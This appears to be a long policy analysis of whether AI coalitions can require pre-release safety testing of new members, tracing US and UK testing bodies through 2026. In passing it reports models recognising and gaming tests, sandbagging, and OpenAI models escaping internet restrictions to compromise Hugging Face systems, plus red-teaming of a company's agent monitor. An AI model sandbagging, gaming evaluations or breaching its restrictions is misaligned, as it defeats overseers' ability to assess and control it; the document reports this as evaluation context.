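# Can AI coalitions require safety testing of new members when their founders weaken their own?

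## What a testing condition asks, and how a founder can weaken its own testing

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Since 2023, several governments have set up public bodies to examine these models for dangerous abilities, and ten of these bodies have worked together in an international network since November 2024. In 2026, some governments went further and called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. If states with that aim form an AI coalition with rules of admission, testing would be an obvious entry condition, meaning something a state must do or promise before the coalition admits it. But the founding states are an awkward model for newcomers, because several of those that created the first testing bodies have since renamed them, narrowed their work, stopped publishing results or obstructed another founder's tests. Judging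 which of these changes matter a great deal and which hardly matter requires a fairly exact understanding of what testing involves.

### What a state would have to show

Pre-deployment testing checks a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before its release. The developer can run the tests, as can a public body such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) or an independent evaluator such as the non-profit METR. Testers give the model tasks that stand in for real harm, such as planning a network intrusion or advising a novice on a pathogen, and try to bypass its safeguards. The results can change a release. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing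 biological weapons. It also reports that reliable testing has become harder because models now more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them, so a state could test every model and still miss something dangerous.

To prove it meets a testing condition, a state would need a body competent to run the tests, access to the models, a rule that makes developers comply, and some published results.

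Most states lack the staff to run such tests alone, but they may not need to. The British and Canadian institutes plan to share information on frontier risks and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). An applicant could plausibly rely on another country's competent institute in this way, though its testing would then be limited by that institute's access to models.

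Access is a tester's practical ability to examine a model, including when, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides it into access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. With black-box access, a tester can send queries and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access also shows some of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives access to all the internals and lets the tester retrain the model. Deeper access reduces false negatives, in which the tester misses a dangerous ability the model has. The time evaluators get ranges from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a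 week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A tester without access before release has to use the commercial product. The developer's guardrails can hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, and query caps may leave the results statistically weak. Any warning also comes after the public has the model.

Testers with early access through an interface can miss sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance by the model. METR cautioned that its set-up for a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 model was "not robust to sandbagging". The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, cited that caution in support of terms that would give the European Commission every level of access that a developer gives its own employees.

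Developers who cooperate voluntarily can stop, so a serious testing condition would also need a rule behind it. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor any action when public and company assessments differ. Britain launched the first public AI safety institute, but the committee found ten gaps in its arrangements, which together make a fairly good list of what a full testing regime needs. Britain has no statutory power to obtain models or halt a deployment, for example. It also hasn't defined which harms it would accept, so even a clear test result has no fixed consequence.

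*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two rules that exist elsewhere. Signatories to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that qualified independent evaluators examine their models. An Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. An annual compliance audit differs from a test of each new model, and a coalition would have to decide which it wants.

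A state also needs jurisdiction over developers to enforce a testing rule. As the Commons committee noted, firms headquartered in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most frontier models. Nearly every likely applicant to a coalition is in the same position as Britain or a weaker one. Such a state can regulate the sale and use of a model on its own territory, but it can hardly make a foreign developer hand over a model weeks before launch unless its market is large enough to matter to the developer. The same rule would require the United States to constrain its own largest AI companies, while a state with no frontier developer might need to do little more than sign.

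The other members rely on publication to check any of this. Complete openness would be unwise, because test materials on biological weapons or cyberattacks are useful to attackers. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026) summarises a workable proposal from the Canadian institute that evaluators should openly state the purpose and method of a test but withhold sensitive datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards. By that standard, a government that publishes nothing cannot justify all of its secrecy on security grounds.

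Even a state that showed all of this would have covered only part of the risk, since the condition concerns release and models can cause harm without being released. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues therefore recommend embedded assessments, in which outside evaluators work inside a company with access similar to that of employees. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. A coalition that used the standard wording, "testing before release", would leave out such assessments.

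### How public testing began

Leaders from ten countries and the European Union discussed the testing of frontier models with the heads of the main Western AI companies on 2 November 2023, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's summary of the session, records their agreement that models should be tested both before and after deployment. Developers remained responsible for testing their own models, while governments recognised that they had an increasing role in ensuring external evaluations of models developed in their countries. A UK government press release described this as a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models to the companies alone. TIME later reported that Britain launched its AI safety institute at the summit and the United States announced its own.

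The wording was loose from the start. Governments would "plan, depending on their circumstances" to invest in public testing, and would plan to share results with countries where a model was due to be deployed, if they could do so safely and appropriately. This loose wording had consequences within months. In 2024 a different Commons committee, on science, innovation and technology, found that the new institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment tests. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that the committee wanted the next government to identify any developer that had refused access, contrary to what companies had agreed at the summit.

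The same ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul and on 21 May 2024 adopted the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. They declared a "shared ambition" to develop a network of institutes and spoke of cooperation based on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity". Reciprocity is the closest the early texts come to the idea that a state should do what it expects of its partners. But the signatories were writing about scientific exchange and attached no duty to the word.

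Signing at Seoul did not guarantee membership. Germany and Italy had signed and were potential members. But in September 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the final member instead. Neither the Seoul text nor the later mission statement contains criteria that would explain the choice.

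The Network began at a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. Its members were the institutes or equivalent offices of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, the Republic of Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Commission. Before the meeting, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) had urged members in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* to work towards consensus on some safety practices, especially safety frameworks, the documents that set out how companies will manage dangerous abilities. The members did not include a safety framework in their founding text.

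The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) is short and carefully worded. The members describe themselves as technical organisations and the Network as "intended to be a forum". They name four areas of work, which are research, testing, guidance and inclusion. For each area they write "we plan" and add "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". On testing, they plan to work towards common best practices, and this work "may include" joint exercises and sharing results from domestic evaluations.

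The Network's mission statement does not oblige members to test any model, before or after release. It sets no minimum standard for institutes, no duty to publish, no criteria for admission, and no procedure for removing a member that gives up testing. A government could therefore close its institute's laboratory without breaking a Network rule. It would have departed from a plan it had announced, but that is a weaker complaint than a double standard, which means holding others to a rule that one does not keep oneself, without a relevant difference that justifies it. A founder becomes open to that charge when it demands testing from newcomers, and the mission statement contains no such demand.

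The Network's early practice matched its text. Its first joint exercise, which the U.S. Department of Commerce described at the launch, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, one kind of factual error and performance in several languages. Meta had already released the model, so this was not a pre-deployment test. The main lesson was that small differences in how two teams run a test can change the result. That is a practical obstacle for any entry condition, because two states may both report that they tested a model and mean different things by it. The Network took a new name in December 2025 and completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026, when it still had only its original ten members.

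No AI coalition is known to have a binding testing condition for entry. The Bletchley, Seoul and San Francisco texts contain none. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing before launch (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and suggested that United Nations members consider a new supervisory body, but a call of that kind has no members to admit. Burnham's "Manchester Compact", which Britain hopes the G20 will agree to during Britain's 2027 presidency, is a proposal with four guardrails, one of which is checks by independent experts. The European Union does require candidate states to adopt its law, including its AI law, but it is hardly an AI coalition. For now, the dispute over founders and newcomers concerns voluntary commitments and proposed terms.

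### Six measures of a founder's testing

"Weakened" is too vague a word for the changes that founders have made since 2023. Six measures make it more exact.

| Measure | What to look at | What would count as weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Name | The title of the testing body | The title no longer refers to safety or testing |
| Remit | The risks and models that the body may examine | The government removes a class of serious risk from its work |
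| Access | When the body gets a model, for how long and with which safeguards off | Models arrive later, for less time or with less open to inspection |
| Legal force | Whether the state can compel a test or stop a release | A duty turns into a request, or a power lapses |
| Publication | Which rules, methods and findings outsiders can read | Material of a kind that used to be public stays private |
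| Staff and money | The people and budget available for testing | Cuts or departures reduce the number or depth of tests |

Access matters most among these measures, because a testing body that doesn't get a model in time can't test it, however good its staff and statutes are. A change of name is the weakest evidence, although it is the easiest to notice.

Norland, an invented country, renames its AI Safety Institute the Office for AI Competitiveness. Developers still send the office every new model five weeks before launch, with the refusals switched off, and the same forty people test it. Sudland, also invented, keeps its AI Safety Institute under the same name, but developers stop sending models early, so the staff now start testing on the day customers get the product. Only Norland could still satisfy a condition on pre-deployment testing, though the press would report its change of name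 and might well miss the change in Sudland.

AISI came close to Sudland's position in 2026. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute before release, then reversed the decision, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph. The institute kept the same name throughout. The cause of a change also needs separate attention. Here one founder put another founder's access at risk, and it would be odd to blame Britain for a risk it didn't choose.

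Two measures can also move in opposite directions. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) describes an American framework that has come to work much like a licence but that the administration had not made public by mid-October 2026. This is a gain on legal force, or something near it, but a loss on publication, and a single verdict of "stronger" or "weaker" would hide one of the two. Similarly, a body that stops studying biased outputs to concentrate on biological weapons has a narrower remit but may test frontier models better than before.

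A founder that cuts its testing period from eight weeks to four has weakened its testing compared with its own past, but it applies no double standard if it asks applicants for only two weeks. A founder that never had a binding rule has nothing to weaken, but it would apply a double standard if it insisted on one for everybody else.

### Legitimacy and credibility

Critics of a founder's conduct often fail to distinguish complaints about legitimacy from complaints about credibility. A condition is legitimate if the coalition has the right to set it and others have reason to respect it. It is credible if others believe that the coalition will apply it as written to everyone and that the promised benefits will follow.

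A testing rule can be legitimate without being credible, or the reverse. If a coalition adopts a rule by a fair vote and for good reasons, but every applicant privately expects the largest member to get an exemption, the rule may be legitimate but lack credibility. A powerful state might also force its neighbours to test by making threats that it reliably carries out. They would believe the threats and still deny its right to demand testing. Credibility depends largely on what applicants predict the coalition will do, so a founder's record is direct evidence. Legitimacy depends on an argument about rights and reasons, and the record matters only if it is relevant to that argument. A founder that weakens its own testing gives applicants grounds to doubt that the coalition will apply its condition evenly. But the danger that justifies testing a model stays the same whatever the founder does,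 so the damage to legitimacy depends on whether a founder must follow a rule to have the right to set it.

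## The United States: from the AI Safety Institute to CAISI and an unpublished testing framework

The United States matters more to a testing condition than any other founding state because it has jurisdiction over the companies that develop many of the leading models. Its testing body has had three names since 2023 but has done much the same technical work throughout. The larger changes came in 2026 and affected who decides what happens after a test and who may read the rules.

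### The baseline of 2024

President Joe Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023 led to the US AI Safety Institute, which was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. NIST writes technical standards and doesn't regulate companies, so the institute depended on developers' consent from the start. Its first budget was $10 million, and in August 2024 it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the online reference page *US AISI*.

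Under these agreements, NIST would get each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every frontier developer.

The institute published results anyway. It worked with its British counterpart to test an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the autumn of 2024 and then OpenAI's o1, and the two bodies issued a joint report on each model before the end of the year. A competent public tester had early access and outsiders could read the findings, which is close to what an entry condition would require. Only a binding rule was missing, and because the agreements did not require the institute to publish, it was easy to stop later.

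In November 2024 the institute also began chairing a taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security, or TRAINS. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as the Defense Department (including the National Security Agency, NSA), the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. They planned joint tests on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks, among others. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Counting only the institute's employees understates the American effort, because much of the government's weapons expertise is in other agencies.

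President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, but the institute and its agreements with the two developers remained in place. In February, *How AI safety is dying in government* (Axios, 2025) reported that the administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, who were easier to dismiss. Most of the institute's staff were probationary. By March the office had escaped the cuts because of objections in Congress, support from the technology industry and the staff's expertise, according to *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (Axios, 2025). Musk's company, xAI, had signed an agreement with the institute while his cost-cutting team, DOGE, was targeting the office.

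### What the Commerce Secretary changed in June 2025

In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described the administration's draft announcement, which kept "safety" in the institute's new name and left its responsibilities largely the same. On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

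Lutnick gave his reasons in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). He complained that national security had for too long been a guise for censorship and regulation, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators. The department expected AI to bring large economic and security gains. It wanted to use its scientific and industrial expertise to understand fast-developing systems and find vulnerabilities and threats in American and foreign ones. It also wanted to give industry a main government contact for testing and joint research.

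A week earlier, Lutnick had told an awards ceremony that people want a place to go to find out whether someone has checked a model and whether it is safe, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Biden's officials could have made the same case for testing. Lutnick added that the government would not regulate. The administration's position was thus that the state should examine models but let developers decide whether to take part.

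CAISI received a fairly full testing programme. It was to lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also assess the abilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign AI and the state of international competition. It would check adversaries' systems for backdoors (hidden features that let someone else control or subvert a system) and other covert malicious behaviour.

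Lutnick did not mention covert behaviour in American models, although this is one of the main worries of researchers who study loss of control. The omission may not have mattered much in practice, because the official list of risks was open-ended and CAISI's researchers have since written about models that cheat on evaluations of AI agents.

CAISI's international task is more awkward for a coalition. Lutnick instructed CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and to help ensure American dominance of international AI standards. If a coalition required its members to test American models before allowing their sale, CAISI could see that as the kind of rule it was told to resist. A founder with such a policy can still ask others to test their own models, but it would have trouble asking them to do so while refusing to let them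 test its companies' products.

CAISI stayed inside NIST, kept the voluntary agreements and continued to work with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. Its partners in the Commerce Department included the Bureau of Industry and Security, which became important a year later because it administers export controls.

Carvao (2025) argued that the new name marked a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness, but MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing with support from both parties. Later events mostly supported MacKenzie on testing, because CAISI kept evaluating models and published an assessment of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Carvao has the better case on CAISI's remit, and the Congressional Research Service also sees a shift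 in federal policy from AI safety, such as aligning systems with human values, to AI security, such as protection from cyberattacks.

### More agreements and less influence in spring 2026

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its new model, Mythos, was so good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities that releasing it publicly would be too dangerous. The company gave a limited group of organisations access to look for weaknesses. The announcement made testing urgent for an administration that had so far regulated AI lightly, and CAISI was the obvious body to do the testing.

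On 5 May, the Commerce Department announced agreements that allow CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release, Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The department had also renegotiated the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's directives and Trump's AI action plan. On paper, CAISI now had access to five major developers, up from the two the Biden administration had started with.

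CAISI's position within government was much less secure. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall replaced him. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website describing the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

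Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million, with $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. The regular appropriation is no larger than the institute's reported first budget, although there are now more developers and the models are far more capable. The British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million, the most the appropriations committee's ceiling allowed. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million.

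It is less clear how much CAISI has published. An article on a little-known website, *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), credits it with a public record of more than forty evaluations. That figure is uncertain because CAISI may have completed many evaluations and published only a few. CAISI did evaluate the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST lists that evaluation among its public updates, along with joint work with the British institute and an agreement to support evaluation when federal agencies buy AI. Transformer considers CAISI's technical staff among the best in Washington. However, neither officials nor companies are legally required to listen to them.

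### The executive order of 2 June

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after postponing an earlier version that reportedly gave the government 90 days to review a model. The signed text, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026), allows up to 30 days.

First, security agencies develop classified benchmarks for the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director consults other officials and decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model still in development meets that threshold. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, and may work with the government to choose those partners.

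Press reports often shortened this to 30 days before public release. The period actually ends when the first outside partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government could see a model earlier than those reports suggest. But 30 days is a maximum, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could comply by offering access for one afternoon.

The new arrangement also has a narrower remit than CAISI. It covers models based only on their cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. CAISI's voluntary agreements could still cover that model. The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work, and they must consult several offices, including the Commerce Department, acting through NIST.

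Trump said he would not stifle the industry with burdensome regulation, but he accepted that advanced AI raises national security concerns that agencies must handle together. The order keeps testing voluntary, and its testing section may not be read as authorising mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considered the order's basic structure sound and its lack of compulsion the main failing. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, criticised the order for relying on broad executive discretion and for trying to bypass the usual process of making rules and holding officials to account.

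### The halt to public reports

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would continue testing models internally and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

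The White House did not specifically defend the pause to the newspaper. A spokeswoman said Trump's AI agenda involved the whole of government, with many agencies contributing. Security could justify withholding some findings, but it would hardly justify withholding the fact that a test took place or its general result.

The pause was also incomplete. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the testing body's official page under its newest name, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2. The Chinese company Z.ai released that model on 16 June, a week after the reported instruction. One assessment is thin evidence of a policy, but if the pattern holds, the United States publishes findings about its rivals' models and keeps those about its own companies' models private. An applicant would reasonably ask why secrecy protects the public in one case and not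 the other. One possible answer is that anyone could already download and study GLM-5.2's weights, so a public assessment disclosed little that others could not find themselves.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

In the second week of June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the action as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The company may have had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones.

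The reported cause was a weakness in the models' safeguards. KQ2, a local news outlet, reported fears that users could get around them. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon had raised safety concerns with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on its abilities. But in Transformer's account, the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among officials and business leaders with access to the president.

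Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action arbitrary because it followed no formal test and no agreed threshold for danger. The article also objected that the government had used export law for a purpose it was not meant for, and had acted after customers had come to rely on the model. These objections are fair, but the weakness Amazon reported may still have been real. A government that learns of a serious flaw might be right to act the next day, even if its testing rules are unfinished. The action shows that the government is willing to stop a release, but it is little evidence of the quality of American testing.

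The Commerce Department allowed both models to return on 1 July (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*). The government had also asked OpenAI to limit a release. On 26 June, the company launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of opening it to everyone as planned. The administration cleared a broad release on 8 July.

Commentators with quite different politics drew the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, saw the cases of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirming its writer's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would really be an involuntary system of prior approval. In August, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* made the argument from the left. Adam Conner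 wrote both that article and the October analysis in Lawfare that calls the arrangement de facto licensing, so the two count as one opinion.

Conner argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. The government now sets the standard a model must meet, decides who gets early access and influences when the public gets the model. Developers have seen what happened to Anthropic and will respond to government requests with that in mind. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to the government having this power without a statute, public rules or a route to the courts. He asks what would stop a president from giving early access to one political party's committee and refusing it to the other's.

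The evidence for de facto licensing is good but rests on two cases within a month. OpenAI's decision to narrow its launch is the stronger case, because the company complied even though no export control applied to GPT-5.6. But developers were not told what they had to do to get approval, as they would be under an ordinary licensing system.

### A framework outsiders cannot read

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework. An official said that agencies had met the deadline and were discussing next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government did not disclose the document, the test metrics or when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

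In mid-October Conner listed questions that outsiders still could not answer: which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it, and whether it barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last is a real concern because the administration had asked companies to withhold new models from British testers, a request since withdrawn. If the framework does bar sharing, a state that relied on a partner's institute for its testing could find that the institute had no models to test.

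The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. In November the administration declined to produce key documents despite that agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. That refusal makes the secrecy hard to explain as a delay in publication.

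The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises a system in which the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside checks for errors. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners. The federation proposes that NIST publish such criteria and that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards. Both changes would leave the sensitive benchmarks classified, so the government could open up much of the system without helping attackers.

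Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) meanwhile relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The move could give the testers some of the influence they lacked in June, but it could also make unwelcome findings harder to deliver. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which carries an Associated Press report of 8 November, raises that concern about independence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), another copy of the same report, describes the centre as tiny, without a permanent leader and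 no longer publishing its research.

By then the centre had its third name. On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI, and CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. NIST describes the centre's tasks in almost the same words as in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

The same day, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Like the annual audits in Illinois, these audits would not by themselves meet a condition requiring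 pre-deployment testing.

### The record on six measures

The table compares each stage with the one before it, beginning with the change from the institute of late 2024 to CAISI.

| Measure | June 2025 | Spring 2026 | June and July 2026 | August to early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Weaker: "safety" goes | No change | No change | New name, no visible effect on testing |
| Remit | Somewhat narrower: security comes first | No change | Mixed: a new track covers cyber abilities only | Unclear: the framework is secret |
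| Access | No clear change | Stronger: agreements with more developers | Probably stronger: up to 30 days for covered models | Unclear: nobody outside knows the uptake |
| Legal force | No change: voluntary | No change: voluntary | Stronger over releases, but no power to compel a test | Slightly stronger: dated but voluntary commitments on audits |
| Publication | No clear change | Weaker: a page on agreements disappears | Weaker: public reports pause | Weaker: the government withholds the framework |
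| Staff and money | Little change after threatened cuts | Mixed: some extra money, a director removed | Mixed: security agencies join, CAISI loses influence | Weaker at CAISI: senior officials are due to leave |

Critics who conclude that American testing has weakened can cite the last two rows. CAISI publishes less than its predecessor did, has little money for its task and could not influence the government's most drastic decision with its evaluations. Transformer adds that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic issued with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. This may point to weaker American testing, but CAISI may also have found problems that the companies did not attribute to it or that the government kept private.

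The rival claim is that the American regime grew stronger and became secret. In 2024 the government could ask two companies for early access and had no obvious way to keep a model off the market. In the summer of 2026 it removed two models, delayed a third and had testing agreements with five developers. That comparison makes it odd to describe the United States as a founder that lost interest in frontier risks.

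But the government's power to stop a release doesn't show that its testing is good. Export controls gave Washington a way to punish or stop a developer, and the threat may well persuade developers to hand over models early. Outsiders can see no rule that connects a particular test result to a particular decision. The best-supported reading is that control over releases grew, access to models probably improved, publication got worse, and the depth of the tests is unknown.

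As a founder, the United States could perhaps meet a condition that members test their frontier models before release, at least for cyber abilities and for the companies that cooperate. But to prove this to the other members, it would have to show them documents that it has refused to release at home.

### Holding an applicant to a rule it cannot read

Suppose a coalition adopted American practice as its standard, and a small country with one AI developer applied to join. The developer is about to release a model that is good at finding software flaws. The government needs to know whether the model is "covered" and must be tested, but the threshold is classified. If the developer releases the model untested and the coalition later decides that it was over the threshold, the country will have broken a rule it couldn't have known applied. The country could avoid this by having every model tested,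 but it would then carry a heavier burden than the founder does.

The country would also have no defence against unfair treatment. An applicant rejected under a public rule can show that it met the terms, or that an existing member did not, but under a secret rule it has to take the founder's word on both points. The other members can't tell either whether the coalition refused the applicant for poor testing or because of an unrelated quarrel. This damages credibility directly, and it also damages legitimacy because a state has little reason to respect a demand whose content is kept from it.

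There is a good argument for keeping test questions secret, because developers who knew every benchmark could train their models to pass. A defender of the American approach could use it to argue that all serious testing needs secrecy. But it doesn't justify hiding from applicants the risks a test must cover, the threshold at which a duty begins, the minimum time for testers or the consequence of a bad result.

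Another possible reply is that Washington could show the framework to friendly governments in confidence. This would answer much of the objection for governments that already exchange intelligence with the United States. It would do little for a state such as Kenya if Washington did not trust it to that degree, and a parliament could not debate the terms before agreeing to them. Even American developers may have difficulty. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that most staff at the AI companies lack security clearances and so could not read about how a classified system works.

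A coalition could still ask applicants to do safety testing, but it would have to write its own standard, because the American framework can't serve as one while it stays secret. That standard could draw on some American material. CAISI has published a draft on how to evaluate uplift, the extra help that a model gives to someone attempting a task, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. The draft covers methods and doesn't bind any developer, but applicants can read it and object to it.

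## The United Kingdom: a renamed institute that depends on others for access

Britain's position is nearly the reverse of America's. Its government has said fairly openly what its testing body, AISI, is for, and other countries have used AISI as a template, but Britain has little authority over the companies that build most frontier models. Britain dropped "safety" from AISI's name in February 2025, almost four months before the United States did the same with its counterpart, which raised the question of whether Britain was retreating from safety work. The record since then offers little evidence that it was. AISI faced a more serious problem in September 2026, when the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from British testers.

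### What Peter Kyle changed in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI would gain a criminal misuse team that worked with the Home Office, and would assess frontier models with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

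The government also named two subjects that AISI would not focus on, bias and freedom of speech. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and were not deciding what counted as discrimination. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, that his department was handling bias through other programmes, such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of remedies for bias and discrimination. But he named nobody who would examine frontier models for bias, so that work may not have been assigned to anyone.

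Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a new team and a list of excluded subjects. In the same press release, AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, made the more defensible claim that the institute had focused on security from the start.

The risk that people lose control of advanced AI systems is a good test of both claims, because it needs no human attacker and a security programme built around criminals and hostile states could easily leave it out. Kyle kept it in, telling the Munich conference that AISI's researchers wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic. He repeated to Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves. The American commerce secretary, who renamed his own institute that June, gave no comparable assurance about American models.

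In the Munich speech, Kyle also said he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and that the government would share the results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. He stressed that testing was "not a barrier to market access". A coalition that required its members to hold back models that failed a test would go further than Britain intended to go itself.

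### The criticism from the AI Now Institute

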